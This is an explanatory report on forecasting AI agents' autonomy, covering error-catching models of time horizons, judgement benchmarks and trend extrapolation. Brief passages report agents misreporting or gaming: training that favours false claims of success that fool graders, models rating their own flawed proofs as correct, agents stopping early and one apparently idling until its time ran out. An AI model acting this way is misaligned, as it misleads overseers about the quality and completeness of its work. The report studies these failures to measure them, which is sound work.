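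Judgement takes more time or money to train because someone has to know the right verdict. For a research proposal, finding the right verdict can mean paying several experts to read it or waiting months for the experiment's results.

If a program scores only the finished code, the agent has no incentive to report failure honestly, because a failed attempt gets zero whether the agent admits the failure or hides it. If a false claim of success sometimes fools the grader, training favours making such claims.

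Redwood Research points out that easy verification helps in two ways: companies can train on the task, and the agent can check its progress while it works. Redwood's ranking of three groups of tasks suggests that checking during the work matters more. Agents do best on tasks they can check themselves, and much worse on tasks that a company can score in training but the agent can't easily check. They do worse still on tasks that are hard for anyone to check, but Redwood thinks this last gap is much smaller.

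Broader evidence fits this account. Epoch AI looked for faster progress across several measures of AI capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify. Progress on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test done without outside tools, did not speed up similarly, although only about a year of earlier data was available for comparison.

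### What catching errors does to a time horizon

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why agents fail on long tasks in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, with length measured in human working time. If errors arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of getting through a task of length $t$ without one is

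$$p(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

In this basic form the model has no separate term for repairs, but adding one is easy. Suppose the agent catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors before they do any harm. The errors that remain arrive at rate $\lambda(1-c)$, so

$$p(t) = e^{-\lambda(1-c)t}$$

Setting $p(t)$ to one half and solving for $t$ gives the 50% horizon:

$$h_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda(1-c)}$$

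For an agent that makes one error every two hours, the results are:

| Share of errors caught | Time between uncaught errors | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 90% | 20 hours | 13.9 hours |
| 99% | 200 hours | 139 hours |

Raising the share of errors caught from 50% to 90% makes the horizon five times as long, even though the agent makes as many errors as before. Going from 90% to 99% lengthens it another tenfold. If the agent caught every error, the horizon would have no limit. A measured horizon can rise because agents make fewer errors or because they catch more of them, and METR's chart can't show which.

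Checking can also introduce errors if the agent "repairs" work that was correct. If these harmful repairs occur at rate $\mu$, the horizon becomes $\ln 2/(\lambda(1-c)+\mu)$. For the agent that catches 90% of its errors, one harmful repair every 20 hours would halve the horizon, from 13.9 hours to 6.9.

### Does the constant-rate model fit?

The model makes a prediction that doesn't depend on how many errors an agent makes or catches. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon should always be

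$$\frac{h_{80}}{h_{50}} = \frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln 2} \approx 0.32$$

because $\lambda(1-c)$ appears in both horizons and cancels. The table compares this with measured horizons. The first two rows use the figures that tdo reported, and the others use Metavert's list.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
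| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 95 min | 49 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 114 min | 66 min | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 3.9 h | 70 min | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 2.1 h | 90 min | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 110 min | 54 min | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h | 5.6 h | 3.1 h | 0.18 |

All eight ratios are below 0.32, and the median is 0.18. The ratios are not independent, because METR used many of the same tasks for every model and fitted the same type of logistic curve, which can itself distort the 80% horizon. The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 are also hard to estimate, because they fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. But the newer models' 80% horizons are well above that range, and most of their ratios are no closer to the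 constant-rate model's prediction. The model is probably wrong for METR's task collection as a whole.

A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent makes an uncaught error once an hour on half of its tasks and once every 33 hours on the other half. The constant-rate model is exactly right for each half, but across all the tasks the 50% horizon is 2.6 hours and the 80% horizon is 29 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. This explanation also fits the finding that repeated attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail.

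The fivefold gain from better checking survives this correction only if checking improves on both kinds of task. Suppose the agent in this example was catching half of its errors and now catches 90%. If it improves on both kinds, its 50% horizon rises from 2.6 hours to about 13. If it improves only on the easier half of tasks, the horizon rises to just 3.8 hours, because the agent still fails on the harder half at the old rate. Automatic rewards could produce this uneven improvement, since they help most where checking is already easy.

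### From failed self-correction to machine-checked proofs

In 2023, language models often did worse after reviewing their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, look for problems in their answer and try again, with no outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review, and to 89.0% after two. The models changed right answers to wrong ones (false alarms, in the error model) more often than they changed wrong answers to right ones (catches).

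Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. This keeps the model from replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, but the correct answers aren't available outside a test.

Two years later the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model specifically to judge proofs, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao et al., 2025) describes. The researchers first trained this verifier to grade written proofs as human experts had. They then added a check on whether the faults it pointed out were real, since a verifier could otherwise score well by giving a bad proof the right grade for an invented reason. Finally, they trained a model to write proofs and assess them, rewarding both good proofs and accurate assessments.

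That last reward addressed the model's tendency to call a proof correct when it wrote and assessed the proof in one go, even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. With many rounds of writing and checking, the finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very difficult university mathematics competition.

This was real progress in judgement, because the proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose that proof-checking software could not read. It also depended on reliable grades to train on, which DeepSeek could obtain because mathematicians largely agree on whether a proof is right. That level of agreement is unusual, and experts agree much less about which research project is worth doing.

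In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a form that outside tools can check. In some cases Claude first found and patched bugs that would have made the property false. Such proofs used to take experts years, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

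The proofs for the 123 libraries cover much less of what the software is supposed to do than seL4's proof does. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A library with that guarantee could still calculate the wrong answer. A proof checker catches every error in the proof, so the value of $c$ is close to 100% for those errors, but it catches none of the errors in the choice of what to prove.

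### Large jobs that are easy to verify

Software projects without formal proofs can still gain a lot from checking. In early 2026 Redwood Research estimated that public models, with good supporting software, had a 50% time horizon between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks. Redwood had previously expected a ratio of about four.

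Its explanation is that the agent can write a set of tests and then spend a very long time using them to improve the program. An early bad decision usually doesn't ruin the program, because a test eventually fails and the agent goes back to fix it. Several agents can write tests separately, so that one agent's misunderstanding is less likely to affect all the tests.

Redwood tried this on two software projects that it thought would each take a person 3 to 30 years. After one or two hours of human work on the initial guidance, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each project, though the code was poor in both. On one project, the result matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features.

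The agents did much worse on a hard AI research problem where earlier work had already found most of the easy gains. Redwood estimated that their progress was equivalent to between a few days and a little over a week of a strong professional's work. The agents could easily measure each result, but they were bad at finding good ideas and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

Even on the software projects, the agents tended to decide they were finished before attempting any serious improvements. Redwood had to remind them of their priorities and tell them to keep going. On smaller research projects, Redwood's biggest obstacle was that agents made somewhat bad choices or considered something good when it wasn't. Redwood thinks this kind of judgement is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities.

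In the error model, the horizon would become 20 times as long if the share of errors the agent misses fell to a twentieth of what it was, for example if it caught 97.5% of its errors instead of 50%. That overstates the effect of checking alone, because the tasks also needed fewer new ideas. The estimates also come from one group's experience with a few tasks, most of which it did not identify, and from its own guesses about how long people would take. They are good evidence that easy checking makes a large difference, but weak evidence for the exact factor.

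### Evidence on judgement in 2026

METR (2026) found a similar contrast in June. It ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

METR (2026) then used two more tests of this kind for Claude Mythos 5.1. In Sunlight, an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation is built from rated arguments. Three weeks later, METR (2026) used the argument test again for Claude Opus 5.5.

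The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers two tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes them:

- *Designing evaluations.* Models invented new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers did not consider a single one useful.
- *Scoring philosophical arguments.* Models rated the quality of arguments and did worse than people.

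Designing an evaluation is similar to self-checking, because the designer has to notice when a test would measure the wrong thing and can't rely on a program to detect it. Scoring other people's arguments is less similar, but it tests the same ability to recognise bad reasoning without a tool.

The designs have improved. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". None of the designs was useful, so the bar must be lower than usefulness. These two ratings are also the only data on the trend, and they are too imprecise to plot. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

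*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge AI safety research proposals, but its results so far have been noisy. It gave models 92 pairs of proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

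The sample of 92 pairs is too small to show whether models are getting worse, as these scores suggest, or better. The 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, so even the best original score is hard to distinguish from guessing. The results do suggest that none of these models is close to the human level.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, using the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement.

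One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes is a particularly clear failure to check its own work. While running a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would have suspected the set-up, but GPT-6 Astra treated the empty results as a key finding about what the models could do. No tool would have reported an error, because the software had run as configured.

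In the follow-up three weeks later, Hong found that models tended to rely on their first attempts at research tasks and struggled to pick out the most important findings. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is a serious obstacle to self-checking, because an agent that overrates its first draft has no reason to revise it. It would also undermine the common safeguard of having a model choose the best of several answers, if one of them is its own.

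The scores moved unevenly. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October. A score of 82% also gives little information about whether the model can identify the 18% it got wrong.

### Agents' knowledge of their own working time

People who manage their own work need some idea of how long it will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether AI agents can estimate this for their own work. Three agents predicted how long they would take on each of 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. In separate runs, they did the tasks with no time limit.

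| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6 times | 13 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9 times | 10 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8 times | 6 min |

A typical error of 2.6 times means a ten-minute job might get a forecast of about 4 or 26 minutes. All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes. People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own work will take.

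To separate the agents' judgement from their use of outside evidence, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked them how long 23 finished tasks had taken, first with the full record of the work and then with timestamps and other clues about time removed. GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38, and the other two agents' errors rose to a factor of about 2.6. The agents had been relying on those clues rather than remembering how long they had worked. Short quiz questions accounted for most of the increase for Sol and Astra, and without them the errors were between a factor of 1.4 and a factor of 2.0.

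In another experiment, researchers told agents to work for a set time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable. But Astra did not always work for the whole time. Among 49 of its on-time runs on agentic tasks, it was still doing productive work near the end in 11, rechecked earlier work in 24, and appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up in 14.

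Although the longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, the score was the same for nearly two-thirds of tasks and rose for only about a quarter. An agent that was good at finding its own mistakes should be able to use extra time to improve its work, so this result hints that rechecking is weak. It is only a hint because the agent had already solved some tasks in the shortest run, which left no room for improvement. AgentTime is also a single set of measurements from 2026. Its forecasts concern running time, and an agent could predict that badly and still know that its answer is wrong.

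### No series is long enough yet

None of these results can yet support a forecast of self-checking over two to ten years. METR's evaluation-design task has only two verbal ratings, TASTE has two rounds three months apart, and Epoch's test has two rounds three weeks apart.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the closest thing to a trend. It tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model decided what to try and what to conclude, and the same coding agent did the programming each time. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts. Model efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

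TasteVal measures a kind of judgement, and its result is hard to reconcile with the view that models have no research taste. But every experiment in it returns a result that helps the model choose the next one. It doesn't test whether a model would notice that an experiment was faulty, which GPT-6 Astra failed to do at Epoch. If TasteVal's three-month doubling time held for two more years, there would be eight more doublings, or a 256-fold improvement. With a four-month doubling time, the improvement would be 64-fold. Ten months of data on eight tasks can't reliably distinguish between these doubling times.

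### What a usable yardstick would need

A direct test would start with work whose errors the testers know but the agent does not. Suppose an agent completes 500 tasks and an expensive outside check finds that 200 of the results are wrong. The agent then reviews each result, estimates the probability that it is right, and repairs what it can. The testers can calculate what share of the errors it caught and how often it made correct results wrong.

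They can also calculate a Brier score from the probabilities. An agent that gave the overall success rate of 60% every time would score 0.24, so only a lower score would show that an agent could tell right results from wrong ones.

For autonomy, what matters is whether an agent catches its own errors, but each model makes different errors, so the results are hard to compare. A stronger model makes fewer errors, and those that remain are probably subtler, so it might catch a smaller share than an older model did even though its checking had improved. The test would also need a fixed set of flawed work that every model reviews.

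The scale matters too. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say how fast AI is improving without a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. The share of errors caught fails this requirement. In the error model, going from 50% to 60% lengthens the horizon by a quarter, while going from 89% to 99% makes it 11 times as long. A better unit would be the number of times the uncaught share has halved:

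$$s = \log_2\frac{1}{1-c}$$

An agent that catches 50% of its errors scores 1, one that catches 75% scores 2, and one that catches 87.5% scores 3. If the model is right, each extra point doubles the time horizon. This would put self-checking on a scale that forecasters already use for autonomy. The scoring would not fully answer Lewis, because a step on the test could still correspond to a larger or smaller step in ordinary work.

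Testers would have to run the tasks with and without outside tools, or they would mistake better use of tests and proof checkers for better judgement. To measure honesty, they would compare the agent's final report with the record of what it did. If the agent saw a test fail but claimed success, they would count that as a reporting failure, not a missed error.

The test would also have to be large. Reliably detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in agreement with experts takes about 1,500 pairs per model if each model judges a separate sample, and fewer if every model judges the same pairs. TASTE has 92 pairs. Making sure the pairs are good is at least as hard as collecting enough of them. METR (2026) had to change or remove many of its original tasks, even though a program could score them.

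The hardest part is finding work that an agent can't easily check but testers eventually can. Understanding AI notes that most AI benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified results, unlike much of the work people do. One solution is to have an agent review work before the outcome is known, then wait to score the review. The agent could review a research plan before anyone runs the experiments, or a program before customers spend six months finding its bugs. Each item would be slow and expensive to score, but testers could give the same items to older models that had not seen the outcomes in training. METR similarly tested older models for its time horizon measure, so its first chart already covered six years of models.

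## Extending a trend line

The simplest way to forecast autonomy is to extend the line on METR's chart of time horizons. The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so growth with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates when it estimates horizons. The line is therefore straight because of how the models have progressed, not because METR built that into the measure.

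If the best horizon is now $h$ and it doubles every $D$ months, the time until it reaches $H$ is

$$T = D \times \log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and $D$ is the time each doubling takes. Claude Opus 4.5 is a convenient starting point, with a horizon of about 5 hours in November 2025. A work-month of 167 hours is 33 times as long, which is about 5.1 doublings.

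| Target | Doublings from 5 hours | If each takes 7 months | If each takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 3.0 | 21 months (Aug 2027) | 11 months (Oct 2026) |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 5.1 | 35 months (Oct 2028) | 18 months (May 2027) |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | 60 months (Nov 2030) | 31 months (Jun 2028) |

METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, and its latest estimate is 3.6 months. Faisal reported that by the November 2026 update, recent models could already finish tasks of about a work-week, nine months earlier than a seven-month doubling time would imply. The 3.6-month estimate fits this result well, but the fit is weak support because METR derived the estimate from the same data.

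Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, made the same kind of projection from METR's data on frontier models. At 50% success, a line through models released since 2023 reaches a work-month in September 2027, and a line that starts in 2019 reaches it in November 2028. At 80% success, the dates are September 2028 and August 2030. Malo and colleagues describe these as extrapolations of benchmark performance, not as dates when agents could reliably build and maintain complete software products.

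### Why the rate matters more than the starting point

METR says the error bars on its horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 10 hours instead of 5, every date in the table would be too late by one doubling time, which is 3.6 or 7 months.

An error in the rate shifts the forecast date more for longer targets. Each doubling takes 3.4 months longer on the slow schedule than on the fast one, so the two dates are 17 months apart for a work-month and 29 months apart for a work-year. With a doubling time halfway between the two, the factor-of-two error in the level produces a range of about 11 months. Starting from 5 hours, the uncertainty from the rate exceeds that range after roughly three doublings, at about a work-week. For any longer target, better evidence about the rate improves the forecast more than a more exact measurement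 of the latest model.

Published ranges can leave out the uncertainty that comes from choosing a trend line. Malo and colleagues redrew their sample of models 10,000 times and refitted the line each time, which gave a range of April 2027 to February 2028 for the work-month on the faster trend. That range accounts only for how the models scatter around one line, and the slower trend's date is nine months outside it.

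### Choosing the points

The forecast depends heavily on the trend line's start date. METR's doubling time is 197 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. These correspond to growth by factors of 3.6, 6.9 and 17 a year. At those rates, a 5-hour horizon would grow in two years to about 65, 240 or 1,500 hours.

A late start date makes sense if the process behind the trend has changed, since older models are then weak evidence about the future. But it leaves few data points to fit. METR had only 11 record-setting models in its January 2026 estimates, so one unusual model could noticeably tilt a line that starts in 2024. An analyst who picks the start date after looking at the chart is likely to pick one that makes the recent trend look striking.

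The choice of models affects the estimated doubling time most over short periods. Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5 and raised the horizon from 4.9 to 12.0 hours, a doubling time of less than two months. GPT-5.4 came out a month later with a horizon of 5.7 hours. The doubling time from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.4 is 15 months.

Most analysts keep only the models that set a record when they came out. This prevents small, cheap models from lowering the trend line, but it also favours models that scored high by chance. If METR overestimates one model's horizon, that model enters the chart as a record and may keep slightly better successors off it. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI checked its conclusions with four ways of selecting data, including one that used only the main numbered releases from three companies and two that tracked the best performance on each day. The daily versions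 guard against progress looking faster only because companies release models more often and so add more points. Epoch's main conclusions held in all four.

Fitting errors can also change the trend line's slope. The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 had tended to lower the estimated horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend too steep. The effect was small, because even a 20% correction is only a third of a doubling, and horizons had doubled more than seven times since GPT-4.

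### The break in 2024

Both METR's chart and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provide evidence that progress became faster in 2024. Like Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, the ECI uses the pattern of results to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty. Models that took different tests can then share one scale, which can continue after any single test saturates.

The drawback is that a point has no natural meaning. The current scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores follow from those two. An earlier description by Epoch AI used a different scale, on which the average yearly gain was 0.6 units. Stretching the scale changes the number of points gained per year but not the ratio between the yearly gains in two periods, so the ratio is the more meaningful measure.

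In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models and another to record-setting non-reasoning models. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini, are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. Their line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

The estimated size of the break depends on the method used. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, using data back to December 2021, placed the break in April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before and 15 after. For METR's horizons, it found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024. The April 2026 report, which split models by type, found that the trend for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as fast. All of these analyses show that progress sped up at some point in 2024, but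 their estimates vary too much for a forecaster to rely on any exact ratio.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the slope. Epoch's index of mathematics tests shows the break, but its index for WeirdML V2 does not. An index that gives more weight to tests that companies train for will therefore rise faster, even with the same models and statistical method.

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, but several changes came within the same few months. Companies put more reinforcement learning into training, gave models more computing power while they worked on an answer, and had them write out long chains of reasoning. Epoch cannot separate the effects of these changes. This matters for a forecast because some of the changes could continue for many years and others might only work once.

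### Three curves through the same points

Extending the trend as a straight line means assuming that the doubling time stays constant. Toby Ord's constant-rate model fits METR's tasks only roughly, but it shows what the straight line and its alternatives imply about errors. In that model, the 50% horizon is $\ln 2/u$, where $u$ is the number of uncaught errors per hour of human working time.

If $u$ halves in every period, the horizon doubles in every period, which is the exponential trend. If $u$ instead falls by the same amount in every period, it reaches zero on a particular date and the horizon becomes infinite. Now suppose some errors are impossible to train away, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous. Then $u$ falls toward a floor $u_0$, and if the remaining gap shrinks at a constant rate $r$ from an initial size $a$, the horizon is

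$$h(t) = \frac{\ln 2}{u_0 + a e^{-rt}}$$

This is an S-curve with a ceiling of $\ln 2/u_0$. With one unavoidable error per 100 hours, the horizon would level off at about 69 hours.

**Faster than exponential.** Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, an attempt to date the arrival of superhuman coding systems, modelled this case by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. The total for infinitely many doublings is finite:

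$$4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{4}{1-0.9} = 40 \text{ months}$$

An infinite horizon means that the agent's chance of success never drops below half, however long the task, not that its intelligence is unlimited. With a constant four-month doubling time, the horizon after 40 months would be about 5,100 hours, or two and a half work-years.

Lifland and Jurkovic also allowed for slower growth, in which each doubling takes 10% more time. The table applies all three assumptions to a 5-hour horizon and a first doubling of 4 months:

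| Target | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 17 months | 20 months | 25 months |
| Work-year | 24 months | 35 months | 51 months |
| Ten work-years | 29 months | 48 months | 85 months |

In April 2025 Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Both sets of figures were largely judgements. For people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. If the same is true for AI, later doublings should be easier. Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure whether it is, because AI systems had so far succeeded more through knowledge than through general reasoning.

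*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models. On this fit, growth began to slow on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

Measured horizons have since risen well above that curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the bend. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of between one and a half and two hours on METR's original tasks, which implies a ceiling of roughly three or four hours. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours in April 2026, and even the lower end of its confidence interval is 8.5 hours. METR's change of tasks accounts for only a small part of the gap. Ge and colleagues also left out Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had already added to the chart in December 2025. Its horizon of nearly five hours was above the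 implied ceiling.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve appeared to fit far better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But they fitted their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR's line minimises errors in its logarithm. When errors are measured in raw hours, the newest models dominate the total, so missing a two-hour horizon by 10% counts for more than predicting 12 minutes for a model that manages 4. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable number. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say that they were trying to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to establish a rival one.

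Their other model is more useful. It treats a system's capability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the reasoning training added to it, each following its own S-curve. They prove that a product of several staggered S-curves first grows exponentially and levels off only after the last curve has begun to flatten. The growth rate at any moment depends roughly on how many of the technologies are still improving quickly. A long exponential trend could therefore come from a series of breakthroughs, each driving growth as an earlier one slowed.

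When fitted to METR's data, the two-technology model stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough. METR's November update shows no plateau. The model rules out very little if its defenders can explain every missed plateau by saying that another breakthrough has occurred and adding a new S-curve. It is useful mainly because it shifts the forecasting question to how often advances as large as reasoning training occur.

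### Why past data rarely settle the choice

An S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it is close to the bend. When the horizon is at a tenth of its ceiling, the S-curve is only 10% below the exponential it started from. At the bend, it is at half the exponential's value. METR's usual error in one direction is also about a factor of two, so even a measurement taken on the day of the bend might not reveal it.

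METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and it warns that small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to trust a fitted ceiling, but weaker reasons to believe there is no ceiling, since an S-curve would also show no slowdown at this stage.

Acceleration is just as hard to see at first. If a steady trend and an accelerating one both start at 5 hours and first double in 4 months, and each doubling on the accelerating trend takes 10% less time than the last, their horizons after a year are 40 and 52 hours. That difference is well within the error of a single measurement. After two years, the steady trend reaches 320 hours and the accelerating one nearly 2,100.

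In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss found that four trend shapes, including one that levels off, fit METR's data equally well but give forecasts that differ by years. With a straight line, the 95% interval for when AI reaches a 125-year time horizon runs from June 2031 to October 2033. With a quadratic curve, which accelerates, it runs from July 2028 to March 2032.

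More models will help show whether the trend line bends, but only if they have much longer horizons. Ten more models near the current horizon would mainly make the estimate of today's level more precise.

### Predicting models the fit has not seen

A curve with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any set of past points. A better test is to fit the curve to early models only and compare its predictions with the results of later models.

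Malo and colleagues fitted a straight line to frontier models released in 2023 and 2024, then used it to predict the horizons of eight later models. All eight did better than predicted, and the median horizon was 3.6 times the prediction. That is 1.85 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. The gap is also well beyond METR's usual factor of two.

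The eight misses count as closer to one independent miss than to eight, because a single break in the trend could have caused them all. Most of the models in the fit came before reasoning training, and all the later models came after it became common. The test shows that a simple extrapolation can be badly wrong within a year or so, but not that extrapolations are usually too low. A break in the other direction would have made all eight predictions too high.

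In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI ran a broader test, comparing eight kinds of curve on METR's horizons, the ECI and the indexes for mathematics and WeirdML. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each one to the earliest models, scored its predictions for later models, then added the next model and repeated the process. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across the three measures on which progress had sped up. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

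Someone making a forecast in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line of the winning description, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit it to. Epoch also judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. A straight line and a hyperbola can be close over six months and still differ greatly over five years, so this test is little help in choosing between them for a long forecast.

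The ECI provides a newer test. Epoch fitted its 14-point trend to data it accessed on September 1, 2026, and published a 90% prediction interval for the next record model at each future date. For November 12, the trend line gives 168.0, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and the record rose to 174, just below the top of the interval. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, also gives this score. The trend line does not reach 174 until April 2027, about five months after the model's release.

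In late August the same trend had looked too optimistic. The line had risen to 165.0, but the record was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set in June. An observer could have suspected a slowdown in August and an acceleration in November. Neither gap is enough to reject the line, because the record rises in jumps when companies release new models, and the interval is nearly ten points wide. If the next few records are also five or six points above the line, the case for a new break will be much stronger.

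### Will the faster trend last?

The best argument for further acceleration is that AI systems could speed up AI research. If they help researchers find better algorithms and run experiments, the next generation will arrive sooner and can help more. Each doubling would then take less time than the last, as in Lifland and Jurkovic's faster curve.

They also cited the 2024 break as evidence for that curve, but feedback should bend the trend upward continuously. Epoch found a jump followed by a steeper straight line, as one would expect from a new training method. METR's latest doubling time shows no clear speed-up either. The best sign of a further speed-up is November's record ECI score, which comes from a single model.

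Progress could slow because compute for reinforcement learning cannot keep growing faster than total training compute. Suppose a company used 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning in 2024 and increased that amount tenfold each year, while its total compute grew fourfold. The share would be 2.5% after one year, about 6% after two and nearly 40% after four. Soon afterwards, reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as the total. If rapid growth in reinforcement learning caused the faster trend, progress would then return toward its old pace. The earlier gains would remain, so the trend line would be flatter but start from a higher point.

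The date of that slowdown depends on the starting share and how fast it grew, and outsiders mostly have to guess both. If the starting share had been 10%, reinforcement learning would have reached the limit in about two and a half years, around the end of 2026. Companies could also find better ways to use the same compute, or another technique could take over, as reasoning took over from scaling base models.

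Total compute may grow more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold per year. At that rate, a budget of $10 billion would exceed $2.5 trillion after four years, so growth in spending has to slow eventually. If capability depended only on compute, and compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the horizon would take twice as long to double.

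This argument is stronger for the 2030s than for the next few years. In a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of training compute, power and data to 2030 and judged that companies could probably overcome each bottleneck it examined. Companies are also getting more out of each unit of computing power. According to Epoch's data for November 2026, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

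For a forecast that starts in December 2026 with a horizon of 40 hours, the competing views give these dates:

| Assumption | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| Constant doubling time of 3.6 months | July 2027 | August 2028 |
| Immediate return to 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 |

If the trend levels off instead, the horizon may never reach either target.

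A slowdown should be visible before an acceleration. By December 2027, the horizon would be about 400 hours at the current rate and 130 hours at the old one, a difference larger than METR's usual error. On the accelerating curve it would be about 580 hours, too close to 400 for a single measurement to distinguish. Even detecting a slowdown requires METR to have enough tasks that take people several hundred hours, with reliable measurements of how long people take.

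## Models of what drives progress

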